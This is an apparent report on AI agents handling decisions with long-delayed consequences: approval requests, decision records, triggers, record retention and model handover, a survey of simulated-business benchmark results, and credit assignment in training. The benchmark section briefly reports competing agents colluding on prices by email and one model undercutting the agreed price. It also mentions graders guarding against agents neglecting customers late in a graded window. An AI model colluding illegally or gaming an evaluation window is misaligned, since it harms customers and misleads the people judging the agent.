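chance that the answer changes the decision × gain from the change > cost of asking.

Suppose a manager's time costs $100 an hour and a request takes 15 minutes to read. For a $2,000 order, there might be a 5% chance that the manager would change it and save $400. Asking is then worth $20 and costs $25, so the agent should place the order without asking. For the transformer, even a 2% chance of avoiding a $1.5m loss makes asking worth $30,000.

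An hour spent checking the rule behind the small orders is clearly worthwhile, although no single order justified 15 minutes. If a flaw in the rule wastes $20 an order on average, it will waste $144,000 over the 7,200 orders that the parts buyer places before the first result. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar point about Claude's replies, which they regard as closer to policies than to individual choices because so many people send Claude similar messages.

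The agent should ask people to do more than approve the rule. In the classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, letting people choose each order helped, but occasional guidance from them did not. This was one small experiment with short lead times, but it suggests that the agent should also bring people unusual cases, such as a supplier that has stopped replying.

Asking too often also makes the answers worse. A manager with ten hours a month for approvals can give three minutes each to 200 requests, or an hour each to ten. At three minutes each, the manager will probably approve nearly everything, and the company will have a signature on every order but little actual checking.

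A useful request makes it easy for the manager to disagree. For the transformer in the earlier example, the agent might write:

> We need a decision by noon on 12 March on the $2.0m transformer for the extension. I recommend reserving a production slot. If the extension falls through, cancelling will cost $0.2m. Assuming a 50% chance that the extension goes ahead, the average loss is $0.10m if we reserve, $0.60m if we wait a year, and $0.75m if we order outright. Reserving is better than waiting unless that chance is below one in seven. Do you know of any reason to think it is that low? If nobody replies by the deadline, the offer will lapse and we will in effect have chosen to wait.

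In the request, the agent lists the alternatives, because a manager who sees only a recommendation can do little except agree with it. The agent also asks for a fact that the manager might know and it cannot. Finally, it states what will happen if nobody replies, which an agent should always settle in advance. For an overhaul, the safest default is usually to do the work on schedule unless someone approves a deferral.

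### What the record should contain

A decision record is a dated account of the options, forecasts and reasons behind a decision, stored outside the agent. It has to be written before the outcome occurs. If an order leaves unused parts on the shelf, a record from the day it was placed is the best evidence of whether the order was sensible or careless.

The record needs six fields:

1. Options. The agent should list every choice it considered, including doing nothing, with an estimated cost for each. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether it overlooked a better choice or had a reason to reject it.
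2. Forecasts. Each one should name an event, a date and a probability, so that someone can score it later. Nobody can ever prove that "the compressor should be fine" was wrong. At least one forecast should come due within a few months.
3. Assumptions. These are the facts the choice rests on, where each came from, and how wrong each could be before another option became better.
4. Triggers. A trigger is an observation, named in advance, that obliges someone to reopen the decision. The record should name the person and say how quickly they must act.
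5. Review dates. Someone looks at the decision on these dates even if no trigger has occurred. The last of them is the date on which the decision expires.
6. Owner. This must be a named person with the authority to change the decision, plus a deputy, so that the decision does not lose its owner when someone leaves, as happened with the reboiler at Geismar.

The record should also identify the model, its instructions and the data it used. For routine orders, one record can cover the rule, and exceptions can have their own records.

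The agent should be able to add to a record but not change or delete what is already there. This protects the record from ordinary mistakes and from the kind of behaviour OpenAI reported. An agent that updates its forecast in June should leave its March forecast in place.

### Signposts and triggers

Triggers come from a branch of planning that deals with even longer delays. In the Netherlands, water managers must choose flood defences and reservoirs decades before they know how far the sea will rise or how dry the summers will get. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for making such plans and applies it to the Rhine delta.

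Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough. A dike might work until the sea has risen by half a metre, which could happen in 2060 in one climate scenario and 2100 in another. They then map the measures that could take over at that point and note which early choices would rule out later ones. The planners watch the sea level and switch measures when they need to, so the plan doesn't depend on guessing the right scenario.

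In this method, a signpost is the information that someone tracks, here the sea level. A trigger is the value at which someone has to act. It must come well before the limit, since building the next defence takes time:

trigger = limit − rate of change × (time to decide + lead time).

Suppose a rotor must be replaced once it has lost 2.0 mm, and it loses 0.05 mm a month. Approval takes two months, and getting a new rotor takes another twelve. The agent should therefore ask for approval when the loss reaches 2.0 − 0.05 × 14 = 1.3 mm, or 0.6 mm if the rotor might wear twice as fast. If the agent waited until 1.9 mm, it would have an accurate measurement, but even at the slower rate the rotor would reach its limit twelve months before the new one arrived.

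The oil samples at North Hyde and the inspection reports at Fern Hollow both contained warning signs, but there was no value in either case that required someone to act.

Triggers can produce false alarms. If a monthly test has a 3% chance of one, there is about a 31% chance of at least one within a year, and people soon learn to ignore a test like that. It helps if the first bad reading only requires someone to repeat the test within a few days. People may also be tempted to raise a trigger's threshold as the readings approach it. The owner should have to sign any such change and give a reason that does not depend on this year's budget. Triggers can catch only problems that somebody anticipated, so the record still needs review dates.

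### A record for a deferred overhaul

Here is a record for the compressor from the maintenance example, which is due for an overhaul after five years. The costs and the 8.7% risk come from the earlier calculations. The names, dates and other figures are invented.

| Field | Entry for 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Defer the overhaul of compressor C-7 by one year and inspect it in June |
| Options | Overhaul now: the baseline. Defer without inspecting: $12,000 worse. Defer and inspect: $17,000 better. |
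| Forecasts | The June inspection finds a reason to overhaul early: 10%, of which 3% is false alarms. C-7 fails in service by 1 March 2028: 1.7%. The workshop has room for the job in February 2028: 95%. |
| Assumptions | Without an inspection, the chance of failure is 8.7%, from the manufacturer's records of similar machines. The inspection catches four failures in five. A failure would injure nobody, because the hall is empty while C-7 runs. |
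| Triggers | Vibration is a fifth above the March reading: overhaul within two weeks. Nobody has inspected C-7 by 15 June: overhaul or stop it. A similar compressor fails: the owner reviews the deferral within a week. |
| Review dates | 16 June 2027: check the inspection. 1 December 2027: book the workshop. 1 March 2028: the deferral expires, and C-7 is overhauled or stopped. |
| Owner | J. Pereira, reliability engineer. Deputy: L. Brandt, maintenance manager. |

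The most important assumption is how many failures the inspection catches. The deferral is worth $31,000 and the inspection costs $5,000, which leaves $26,000 to cover the failures the inspection misses. The deferral therefore pays as long as the inspection catches more than about two failures in five. If a technician tells Pereira that it catches only one in three, Pereira can reverse the decision that day without redoing the analysis.

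Under the second trigger, a missing reading is a reason to act. Without this trigger, a cancelled inspection would turn the best option into the worst on the list, with no visible change in the plant.

Agents sometimes write correct notes and then ignore them, so the dates should also be in the company's maintenance system, which will send an alert regardless of what the agent does.

### How long to keep it

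The evidence about a slow decision often arrives after the model that made it has been retired. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, after 22 months. If each model lasted that long, a power transformer ordered under one model would arrive under its successor. At North Hyde, a fourth model would have been in charge by the time of the fire.

Legal minimums for keeping logs can be shorter still. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems must keep the systems' logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a system's errors take five years to appear, six months seems too short for its purpose. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes the system and doesn't record what it decided about compressor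 C-7.

Many purchasing and maintenance agents will fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. That might cover some agents that schedule overhauls, but probably none that buy parts. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, by up to 16 months for the listed uses, so a company should check the dates in the current text.

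Liability lasts much longer than six months. The EU's new product liability directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. The directive protects people, not businesses, so it would not cover a company's lost output when a compressor fails, but it could cover a passer-by injured by the compressor. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and a developer or operator that deleted all its records after six months would have little to defend itself with.

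| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Minimum for high-risk logs under the AI Act | 6 months |
| Claude 3 Opus in service | 22 months |
| Average lead time for a large transformer | about 2.5 years |
| North Hyde, from oil samples to fire | 6 years 8 months |
| Normal limit on EU product liability | 10 years |
| Limit for injuries that are slow to emerge | 25 years |

It seems reasonable to keep each decision record until the equipment has left service and any liability has ended. These records are small. At ten kilobytes each, a year's 2,400 orders would take up 24 megabytes. Full logs are bulky and may contain personal data that the company has a legal duty to delete, so it shouldn't keep them all for 25 years. It can delete most of them sooner, but should keep the ones behind a decision that is still open.

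### Handing an open decision to a new model

When a company replaces its agent, the new model takes over orders that have not arrived and deferrals that have not expired. It needs a list of them, sorted by the next date someone must act. It also needs the contracts, with their cancellation terms, and a clear statement of what it may change without asking.

A newer model reviewing the decision also needs the original readings, because a summary by the old model would pass on the old model's mistakes. Even with the readings, agreement between the two models is only weak evidence that the decision was right, especially if both come from the same developer and were trained on much the same data.

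The company can test the handover before it switches models by giving the new model only the records and asking what happens next, on what date, and what evidence would change the plan. If the new model cannot answer, the record has a gap, and the owner can fill it while people still remember the decision. Bringing back the old model later would not fill that gap. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the models it releases, but the weights don't contain the reasons for deferring a particular overhaul, so any explanation the old model gave years later would be a new guess.

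A new model will sometimes disagree with a decision it inherits. It should not reverse the decision just because it would have chosen differently, since the reversal cost has changed in the meantime. Suppose the old model ordered the $2.0m transformer outright, with no slot on offer, because it put the chance of the extension at 60%. Ordering was better than waiting if that chance was above 56%. Six months later, the manufacturer has bought the steel and cancelling costs 40% of the price, or $0.8m. The new model puts the chance at 40%. If p is that chance, keeping the order is better than cancelling as long as

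(1 − p) × $1.5m < $0.8m + p × $1.2m,

which holds whenever p is above about 26%. The new model is right that it would not have placed the order, and it should keep it all the same. It should add its own forecast to the record, with a trigger at 26%.

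## How current agents handle delayed consequences in simulated businesses

Companies have not used AI agents long enough to see the results of the agents' decisions whose effects take longest to appear. Researchers have instead tested agents in simulated businesses, where an agent trades for months of simulated time and its early mistakes affect its later results. To do well, the agent must notice a delayed effect, trace it to its own earlier decision, act on that diagnosis, and improve its results by doing so. An agent that succeeds at one of these steps can still fail at the next.

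### A simulated produce wholesaler

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulation in which an agent does the buying for a produce wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, all restaurants or caterers. Each morning starts a new conversation, so the agent knows about earlier days only from the company's records and its own notebook. It checks stock, compares suppliers' quotes and places orders. It can also switch on cover for a regular customer, and the simulator then fills any shortfall with local purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

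A bad order can hurt the business long after its due date. When a shelf is empty, sales records leave out the demand that went unmet. A wholesaler whose deliveries fall 10% short for three weeks can lose two-thirds of a customer's orders. Covering the shortfalls prevents this but uses up cash that the agent will need for later stock.

Each of the six simulated businesses has three versions. In the normal version, customers tolerate short deliveries. In the customer-loss version, they order less afterwards. In the supplier-shock version, customers also order less after short deliveries, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable for orders placed from day 21. The agent sees the same information on the first morning in all three. If it protects its customers more and more over the quarter in both the customer-loss and normal versions, it probably isn't responding to the lost orders.

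Researchers can also restart the simulator from any morning with the same future events. They can then change one order and rerun the rest of the quarter to see what difference the order made, which no real company can do.

The graded window is only 90 days, so an agent might profit from neglecting its customers in the last few weeks. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues write off any closing stock that is likely to spoil before it sells. They also charge the agent 30% of the price of the orders it loses from disappointed customers over 28 days. This is similar to charging the overhaul scheduler for the added expected loss on the day it defers an overhaul. Counting only 28 days of lost orders still underestimates the damage if a customer never comes back.

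For comparison, a fixed buying rule applied to the same quarters earns $6,412 a quarter on average. The rule estimates demand from the past two weeks, corrects for the hours when shelves were empty, and orders from the cheapest supplier, keeping a day and a half of spare stock. A scripted buyer that follows wholesalers' usual practices earns $10,795, and a program with perfect foresight earns $16,923.

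### Noticing the effect

Agents are good at noticing trouble when the symptoms arrive every week. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts an agent in charge of ordering for a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six things can go wrong that the agent can't see directly: demand can shift, a supplier can fail, freight rates can jump, the port can jam, quality can slip, and the Suez Canal can close. The agent sees only symptoms, and some are misleading. The supplier's scorecard overstates its performance, and for one week a false alarm at the canal looks identical to a real closure.

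Deb and Krishnan tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on 50 scenarios each. Before each weekly order, the agent had to write down its reasons, and a second language model listed the problems the agent had named. All four agents named between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week of the start. The measure does not penalize false alarms, so an agent that blamed the port every week would score well.

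Agents do worse when they have to check for delayed consequences themselves. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days. The agent has two chances a day to act. It sees its sales at once, but refunds and bad reviews come later and lower the shop's rating. They tested eight models, each with two kinds of supporting software, and measured the share of chances an agent used in its least active 30 days. The averages ranged from 11% to 99%. Three people with no experience of online selling used every chance.

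One run of Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the last day and stopped filling empty places in its catalogue with 83 days to go. A run of Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns.

In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents running a simulated supermarket with 96 products checked or managed one to eight products a day, while the comparison policy dealt with 38. As a result, the agents overlooked 33% to 88% of the products that were selling fastest or had run out.

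An agent can also fail to record what it has noticed. In SMB Bench, Gemini 4 Argon often tried to rewrite its whole notebook at once, which exceeded a size limit, so the simulator did not save it. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving a note. An agent that bought parts this way would not know why it had ordered a part by the time the part arrived.

### Tracing it to a decision

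Far fewer agents worked out that they had caused the trouble. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models in the 323 quarters where short deliveries drove customers away, and in only 69 (21.4%) did the agent write down that falling orders were linked to its own shortfalls. That figure slightly understates the agents' ability to make the link, because an agent that covered every customer from the start had few shortfalls to explain.

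In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed on day 33 that customers were ordering less and blamed outside demand. It did not switch on cover until day 71, after recording that orders had collapsed following its own short deliveries.

Grok 4.7 made a subtler mistake. In both the normal and customer-loss versions of the same business, it concluded that eight days of history showed no sign of shortfalls reducing later orders, so it left cover off until it saw some damage. Eight days without a drop is weak evidence, because the effect takes weeks to build up. Leaving cover off was harmless in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version, orders from the unprotected customers fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual volume. On the last day, Grok still listed the effect as unverified in its notes.

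The best diagnosis came from a run of Gemini 4 Argon that happened to have a comparison group. The agent had covered two customers on day 2. On day 10 it found that these two were ordering as much as ever, while the other four had cut their orders by 40% to 50%. It covered those four the same morning. An agent could set up such a comparison on purpose by changing its policy for a few customers or machines first, provided that the company can withstand the result if the policy is wrong.

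An agent can look as though it is learning from lost customers when it isn't, so it is useful to compare customer-loss quarters with matched normal quarters, where shortfalls drove nobody away. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of customers' orders it covered by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 26 points in normal ones, so the 13-point rise alone isn't evidence that it learned from the lost orders. Across the nine models, the share rose only 1.5 points more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, and no single model showed a clear difference.

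An agent may also write down the wrong explanation and follow it for months. In MerchantBench, one run of Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing its weaker products would send more shoppers to the rest. In the simulator, each product has its own demand, so every removal reduced sales. The shop's range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. The agent could have tested the idea by removing only five products and checking over a few weeks whether the others sold more.

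### Acting on the diagnosis

An agent may diagnose a problem correctly and still not act on it. Researchers first documented this knowing-doing gap in much simpler settings. Deb and Krishnan cite work by Schmied and colleagues on a gambling task, in which models reasoned correctly in 87% of decisions but still passed over the option they had just worked out was best in favour of one that looked good so far.

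In SMB Bench, agents often stocked much less of a product than their own demand forecasts called for. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which an agent had recorded a numerical forecast of demand for a product. In 107 of them, the agent stocked less than 60% of its forecast. After broccoli had run out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase, but it kept ordering too little, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

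Buying less than the forecast can be sensible when food spoils and cash is tight. To test whether it was, Bansal and colleagues took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after a week of frequent shortages, that it should stock more. The models raised the order in only eight of them. When the researchers replayed the quarters with the missing orders placed, the final result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, a large gain in a business where a competent buyer earns about 3%. The replays cover only two models and one kind of note, so they don't prove that all 107 low orders were mistakes, but they make it hard to defend many of them as sensible caution.

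Agents were just as slow to protect their customers. They wrote down the link between falling orders and shortfalls in 69 runs, but covered all six customers within three mornings of doing so in only 12 of those runs, or 3.7% of the 323 quarters. The test is strict, since an agent that covered five customers or took four mornings would fail. Even so, Grok 4.7 wrote down the link in 26 runs and did not pass in any of them.

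A low final score does not show whether an agent misread the situation or read it correctly and did nothing. Comparing the agent with an expert policy may not help. In RetailBench, the expert policy can read parts of the simulator that the agents cannot see, so some of its lead comes from better information. STOCKTAKE avoids most of this problem by giving its reference policy the same weekly reports as the agent. The policy uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of orders in each, and places the order with the lowest average cost.

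At the other end of the scale, Deb and Krishnan use the order-up-to formula described earlier. With demand of 20 units a week, a standard deviation of 4 and four weeks to cover, it keeps stock and orders at about 93 units and ignores every symptom. An agent's score is then

skill = (formula's cost − agent's cost) ÷ (formula's cost − reference policy's cost).

A score of 0 means that the agent did no better than the formula, and a score of 1 means that it matched the reference policy. In one scenario, total costs were $9,101 under the formula, $6,932 under the reference policy and $8,539 under Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet therefore saved $562 of the $2,169 that the reference policy saved, for a score of 0.26. The events in each scenario are fixed in advance, so the same jams and shortages occurred in all three runs.

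| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Scenarios cheaper than the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models noticed problems about equally well, and the two with negative scores named them slightly sooner than the others. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures are mostly in acting. This looks mostly right, but their method cannot completely separate errors in judging a problem from errors in acting on it. The reference policy is given the true odds, for example that a jammed port has an 85% chance of staying jammed for another week, while the agents get only a description in words. An agent that names the jam but expects it to clear in a few days has made a bad forecast, but the scores would count this as a failure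 to act.

One of Sonnet's runs could be an example of either. In week 16, Sonnet identified that the port was becoming congested and skipped its order. By week 22, it had been out of stock for two weeks, with 104 units held up by the congestion. It counted those units as four or five weeks of supply and ordered nothing more by sea. Four weeks without stock cost between $660 and $823 each. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port had cleared. A parts buyer can make the same mistake by counting a late order as stock on hand.

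RetailBench shows a milder version of the gap. GPT-5.5 looked up all the essential information before 97% of its orders and price changes, yet its prices still differed from the estimated best by 18% on average. The agents also had trouble using evidence that was slow to arrive. Each product has five possible suppliers, and a poor one causes returns and bad reviews later. Across all runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best one 21.5% of the time, close to the 20% expected from picking at random.

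### Profiting from the action

An agent can also lose money by doing too much in response to a correct diagnosis. In one STOCKTAKE scenario, the canal closed for two weeks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnosed the closure correctly. It then locked in its freight rate for four weeks, flew in some units, and ordered 80 more with 117 already on the way. That was nearly ten weeks' supply. The agent went on paying for the extra stock after the canal reopened, and its skill score was −1.45.

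Flying in a unit costs $15, and a missed sale costs $20. Ignoring any later use of the unit, air freight pays only if the company would otherwise have more than a 75% chance of losing the sale. Claude Sonnet 5 used it too freely. In each of the nine scenarios where it did worse than the formula, its spending on air freight alone exceeded the whole difference. About 90% of those shipments came during a real disruption, so it was mostly overpaying to solve real problems.

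A company that tracks only shortages would miss large differences in total costs. Grok 4.5 ran out of stock in 24% of the weeks when it had correctly named a problem, the lowest rate of the four models. Sonnet's rate was 34%, but its total costs were much lower than Grok's. Shortages are also a poor guide to whether a diagnosis helped, because the weeks bad enough for an agent to notice a problem are also the weeks when stock is most likely to run out.

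In 859 completed runs of SMB Bench, only 3 of 16 models earned more than the fixed buying rule. The table shows these three and some of the others. Its third column averages the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters.

| Buyer | Normal quarters | Quarters with delayed penalties | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
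| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10,331 | $2,941 | $5,404 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 |

Claude Fable 5.2 earned more than the rule almost entirely because of the normal quarters. When mistakes had delayed penalties, it earned only $48 more. Claude Opus 5.5 earned nearly as much as the rule in normal quarters, but about $7,900 less when mistakes had delayed penalties. A company that tested Opus 5.5 only in a business with forgiving customers would get a very misleading impression of it.

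Many of the weaker results come from buying too little produce. All nine models that Bansal and colleagues studied closely bought 5% to 42% less than the fixed rule did, and the runs that bought less tended to earn less. A small order saves money immediately but drives customers away later.

Protecting customers was not enough by itself either. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both had every customer covered by day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, but Carbon earned $6,881 in the average quarter with delayed penalties, while Argon lost $46. Cover is expensive, so it pays only if the agent also orders enough stock that it rarely needs cover. A smaller model that Bansal and colleagues trained in the simulator had the same problem. It protected its customers more consistently but still lost money on the test business.

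*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) adds investments that take a long time to pay off. An agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1m and no customers. Spending on research or advertising costs money now and brings in subscribers weeks later, while poor service leads to cancellations later. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1m they started with. Claude Fable 5 did best, with $12.6m in its best run. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3m once and went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs.

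A rule that didn't use a language model ended with $15.8m. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its capacity to recent use. The comparison with the agents favors the rule, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulator and kept the best, while the agents had no practice in it. But the result shows that a steady policy can do very well in this market.

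Chen and colleagues also asked the agents to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate early on than three of the models that went bankrupt. This fits the idea that understanding delayed effects helps, though stronger models are probably better at many other things too. The long horizon was not the only difficulty, since no agent tested made a profit when the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days. Some investments may not have had time to pay off, but an agent that understood this could have spent less.

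The supermarket was also hard to run at a profit. RetailBench reports the best run for each of its seven models, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 stayed in business for all 180 days. Both finished with less than the 30,000 they started with; GPT-5.5 had 24,351. The comparison policy, helped by its extra information, finished with 131,510.

MerchantBench has the most useful comparison with people. Three novices finished with an average of 218,000 yuan, while the best combination of model and software, Qwen3.7-Max with memory and planning tools, averaged about 59,000. Ten of the 16 combinations beat a simple rule, which made 24,000. The novices took about 8,300 actions in the year, more than any agent, and kept changing what they sold as the seasons changed. Three people are a small sample, but they had the same tools as the agents and no experience.

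Vending-Bench 2, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine business for a year, with dishonest suppliers and deliveries that arrive late or never. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, and says even the top models make a small fraction of that. In a more recent test, in August, three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 because rivals on the same street take some of the sales.

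The competing agents also began to coordinate their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Price fixing is illegal in many countries, and an investigation can start years after the emails. An agent's balance at the end of one year would include the extra profit but not any later fine.

### What carries over to delays of years

The delays in all these tests are short. In SMB Bench, customers begin to cut their orders within days, which leaves the agent most of the quarter to fix the problem. Sea freight in STOCKTAKE normally takes three or four weeks. The whole CEO-Bench simulation lasts 500 days, less than half the wait for a part that takes three years to arrive. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would recover from an error that takes years to show.

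A simulated business may provide some evidence of whether an agent would avoid an error in the first place. Gemini 4 Carbon, which did best in the quarters with delayed penalties, had also covered every customer by day 14 in normal quarters, where there were no lost orders to learn from. It evidently started with a sensible policy. This is encouraging, because a good starting policy is all that an agent can rely on while it waits years for results. But an agent can tell from common sense that restaurants dislike short deliveries, and it can't work out a particular compressor's failure rate that way.

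The failures that seem most likely to carry over are those that had little to do with delay. When an agent orders less than its own forecast, for example, it makes that error on the day it writes the forecast. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, found that agents often fail to learn even from quick feedback. Their agents ran online stores for a simulated year and haggled with suppliers, so they knew immediately what price they got. Over 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices as the year went on. There is little reason to expect them to learn more from a result that arrives three years late.

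However, the simulated buyers had to make dozens of small decisions a day, whereas a company could give an agent a week to think about one final purchase and have an engineer check the result. The gap between what the agent knows and what it does might then be smaller, but none of these tests settles that question. In the meantime, a company can have ordinary software compare each order with the agent's own forecast and hold any order that falls far below it, which doesn't require knowing how the order will turn out.

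The supporting software also affects the results. In MerchantBench, agents with memory and planning tools finished with 53% more on average than the same models without them. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their developers' own coding tools than in the researchers' simple set-up. A company should therefore test the complete system it plans to use. Most of the models in these tests are out of date, but SMB Bench, published in November 2026, includes some of the strongest current ones, and they still make many of the same mistakes.

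The samples are often small. STOCKTAKE ran each model once in each scenario, and CEO-Bench ran each model three times. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the field. Bansal and colleagues work at the start-up Oro AI, Deb and Krishnan work at QpiAI, and several of the MerchantBench researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3.7-Max came first in that benchmark. Fan and colleagues, most of them also at Alibaba, report that Qwen3.8-Max-Preview learned the most over the year but that GPT-5.6 Sol made over three times as much money. Both Alibaba teams have published their code, and Bansal and colleagues have released their records, so outsiders can check the results.

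A more basic limit is that the designers decided what causes what. Bansal and colleagues began with 42 candidate tasks and kept 18, dropping several kinds of delayed effect that did too little damage in most of the businesses. This was a sensible way to test what agents do when delayed effects are large, but the results don't show how often delayed effects are large. The effects are also much clearer than in real life. A simulated customer who receives short deliveries always orders less, whereas a real one may leave because of a new chef or a rival's discount.

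The evidence in these simulations is also clearer than what an agent scheduling overhauls would see. When four customers halve their orders within ten days, an attentive agent can work out why, but a late overhaul usually produces no visible change to investigate. None of these simulated businesses depends on machines that wear out, so they don't show whether a current agent would keep paying for overhauls after a long run of deferrals that seemed harmless.

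## Training on simulated and replayed outcomes

An AI agent that buys parts can practise in a simulator without waiting three years for each result. The trainer still has to work out which of thousands of decisions led to a good or bad result, and the agent will also learn the simulator's errors.

### Tracing a late result to its cause

Suppose the buyer finishes three simulated years $400,000 over budget after placing 7,200 orders. Credit assignment means working out which of those orders caused the overrun.

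The simplest method, Monte Carlo estimation, scores each order at the end of the run by everything that happened after it. Luck averages out, but this can take a great many runs. Suppose one bad order wastes $10,000, while breakdowns, late deliveries and all the other orders make the three-year total vary with a standard deviation of $1m. The trainer would need about 80,000 runs with the order and 80,000 without it before the difference reached twice its standard error.

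Temporal-difference learning updates the agent's estimates before a run ends. It moves the estimate of how good each situation is towards the estimate for the next situation, so the effect of a late loss spreads back through the run one step at a time. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong estimate this way grows exponentially with the delay.

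Their remedy is to move the reward earlier. In their example, someone who repairs and sells pocket watches wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. Delivery costs arrive later and vary a lot. If the repairer adds the average delivery cost to each repair bill, they can judge the brand from the bills alone. Charging the overhaul scheduler $43,000 on the day it defers an overhaul works the same way.

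When nobody knows the average, RUDDER trains a program to predict the final result from the record of a whole run, then credits each action with the change it makes to the prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards this way does not change which policy is best. But the program needs completed runs, and a company with three-year lead times has very few outside a simulator.

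Trainers of language-model agents often use a cruder method that relies only on the final outcome. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training typically credits the outcome equally to every action along the way, and that the noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers on credit assignment and proves two results that matter for decisions with delayed outcomes. If a trainer can restore the exact situation before an action and try both the action and an alternative under the same conditions, the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. Without such a comparison, written records may not even show whether the action helped or harmed.

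For example, suppose an agent overhauls the compressors that run hot and defers the rest, nobody logs the temperature, and no compressor fails. The hot compressors might have failed without an overhaul. Or they might have been fine without one, and careless reassembly might have damaged the cool ones if the agent had overhauled them. The logs would be identical in both cases, so more logs would not show which is true.

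A company can find out by rewinding a simulator, which it can't do with a real plant. Rewinding reduces the noise, because the same breakdowns and late deliveries can occur in both runs, and their effects mostly cancel out. If that cut the standard deviation of the difference to $50,000, 100 pairs of runs could replace the 160,000 separate runs.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Even if the trainer identifies what caused a late result, training may give that result almost no weight. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If each step is one day, a consequence t days away is weighted by γᵗ.

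| Daily discount factor | Weight after three years | Value today of a $500,000 loss in three years | Equivalent yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0017% | $8 | 3,800% |
| 0.999 | 33% | $167,000 | 44% |
| 0.9998 | 80% | $402,000 | 7.6% |
| 0.9999 | 90% | $448,000 | 3.7% |

A discount factor of 0.99 is common, but with daily steps it gives a consequence three years away about 17 millionths of the weight of an immediate one. An agent trained this way has almost no reason to prevent a breakdown in year three.

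Raising the factor makes learning much noisier. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that the number of samples needed to estimate the value of each action to within a given error can grow as

1/(1 − γ)³.

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies the number of samples needed by a million in the worst case. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) shows that the growth is quadratic instead of cubic when a bad position does only limited lasting damage, but the agent would still need 10,000 times as many samples. Even this improvement might not apply to a final purchase that nobody can repeat.

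Practical algorithms can also fail when the discount factor is high. In an experiment in *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard algorithm learned a task with discount factors up to 0.99 but failed above that.

Using longer steps is often easier. If the buyer batches its orders monthly, three years is only 36 steps, and a factor of 0.99 per step leaves 70% of the weight.

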